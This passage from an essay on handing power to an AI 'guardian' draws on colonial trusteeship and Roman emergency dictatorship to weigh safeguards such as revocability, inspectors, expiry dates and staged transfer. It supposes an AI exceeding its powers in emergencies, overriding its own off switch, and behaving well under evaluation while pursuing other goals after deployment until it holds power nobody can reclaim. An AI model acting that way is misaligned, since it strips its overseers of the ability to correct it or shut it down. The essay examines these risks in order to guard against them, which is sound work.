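- It goes beyond its powers in an emergency, succeeds, and gets approval afterwards.
- The problems it manages overlap with others, so it always has a plausible reason to take on the next one.

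Each step might be sensible and even democratic, which makes it hard to say where people should have stopped.

Revocability is the most important reply, because it would let people remove their guardian, which most colonized peoples could not do. The Roman republic appointed dictators in emergencies for no more than six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned, but he lived among people who could have punished him for staying. An AI that could override its own off switch would stop only if it chose to, or if its designers had found a way to constrain something more intelligent than themselves, which nobody has yet demonstrated. Rost leaves open the possibility that such an AI might choose to accept correction in order to keep people's trust. People would then be relying on its goodwill, which is what Sparrow objects to.

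Some defenders may not want the handover to be revocable at all. In a podcast with Adelstein, the research organization Forethought asks whether people should keep the ability to take back control or "tie ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did to hear the Sirens safely. His crew untied him once the ship had passed the Sirens, but a permanent handover would have no point at which people were released.

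### What the safeguards would require

Kalaw complained that the test applied to the Philippines kept changing. To avoid this, governments would have to publish a test for advanced AI before any developer applied for permission, and state what evidence the developer must produce and how much is enough. The test should cover the systems and the institutions that control them, rather than humanity's wisdom, which nobody can define well enough to measure. People would also have to understand the test. According to *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), AI might produce legal rules based on reasoning that humans cannot follow, or demand standards of care that they cannot meet. If an AI guardian set humanity a test like that, it could keep judging humanity unready indefinitely, even if it acted in good faith.

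An independent judge would need better access than the League's Permanent Mandates Commission had. Inspectors of AI companies would need the power to see what employees see, publish their findings without the company's permission, and stop the work. Neither the companies nor a government trying to win the AI race should control the inspectors' pay or careers. Some inspectors should come from countries that have no large AI companies but would share the danger. Judging an AI guardian would be harder still. Forethought questions whether people could tell if an AI was better than any human at philosophy, and a second AI can help only if somebody can check it.

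A fixed date got the United States out of the Philippines, but setting one for the end of a pause in AI development would be dangerous. If the technology was still unsafe when the pause ended, the mistake might be permanent. Expiry dates would make more sense for special positions, such as a company's exclusive use of a model, an agency's emergency powers or a government's exemption from the rules. The holder would then have to persuade others to renew the position. A safety rule that binds everyone could stay until developers met it, with public reviews on fixed dates to assess what the wait had achieved. People could enforce an expiry date for an AI guardian only if they had a reliable way to shut the guardian down and kept enough trained staff to take over its work.

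Transferring powers in stages would let people practise where they can still recover from mistakes. Developers could release weaker systems first, and stronger ones only after outsiders had studied how people used and misused the weaker ones. The public could start with real decisions about these systems, such as whether a city may let AI decide welfare claims, and could reverse a decision that worked out badly. Each stage would have to lead to the next once people met its conditions, or they could be left with only part of the power, like a colonial council whose governor kept the final say.

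Handing over power in stages is less reassuring when the recipient is an AI, because good conduct in small jobs is only weak evidence of good conduct in large ones. AI safety researchers worry that a model might behave well during evaluation and pursue different goals after deployment. Such a model could pass every stage until it held power that nobody could take back.
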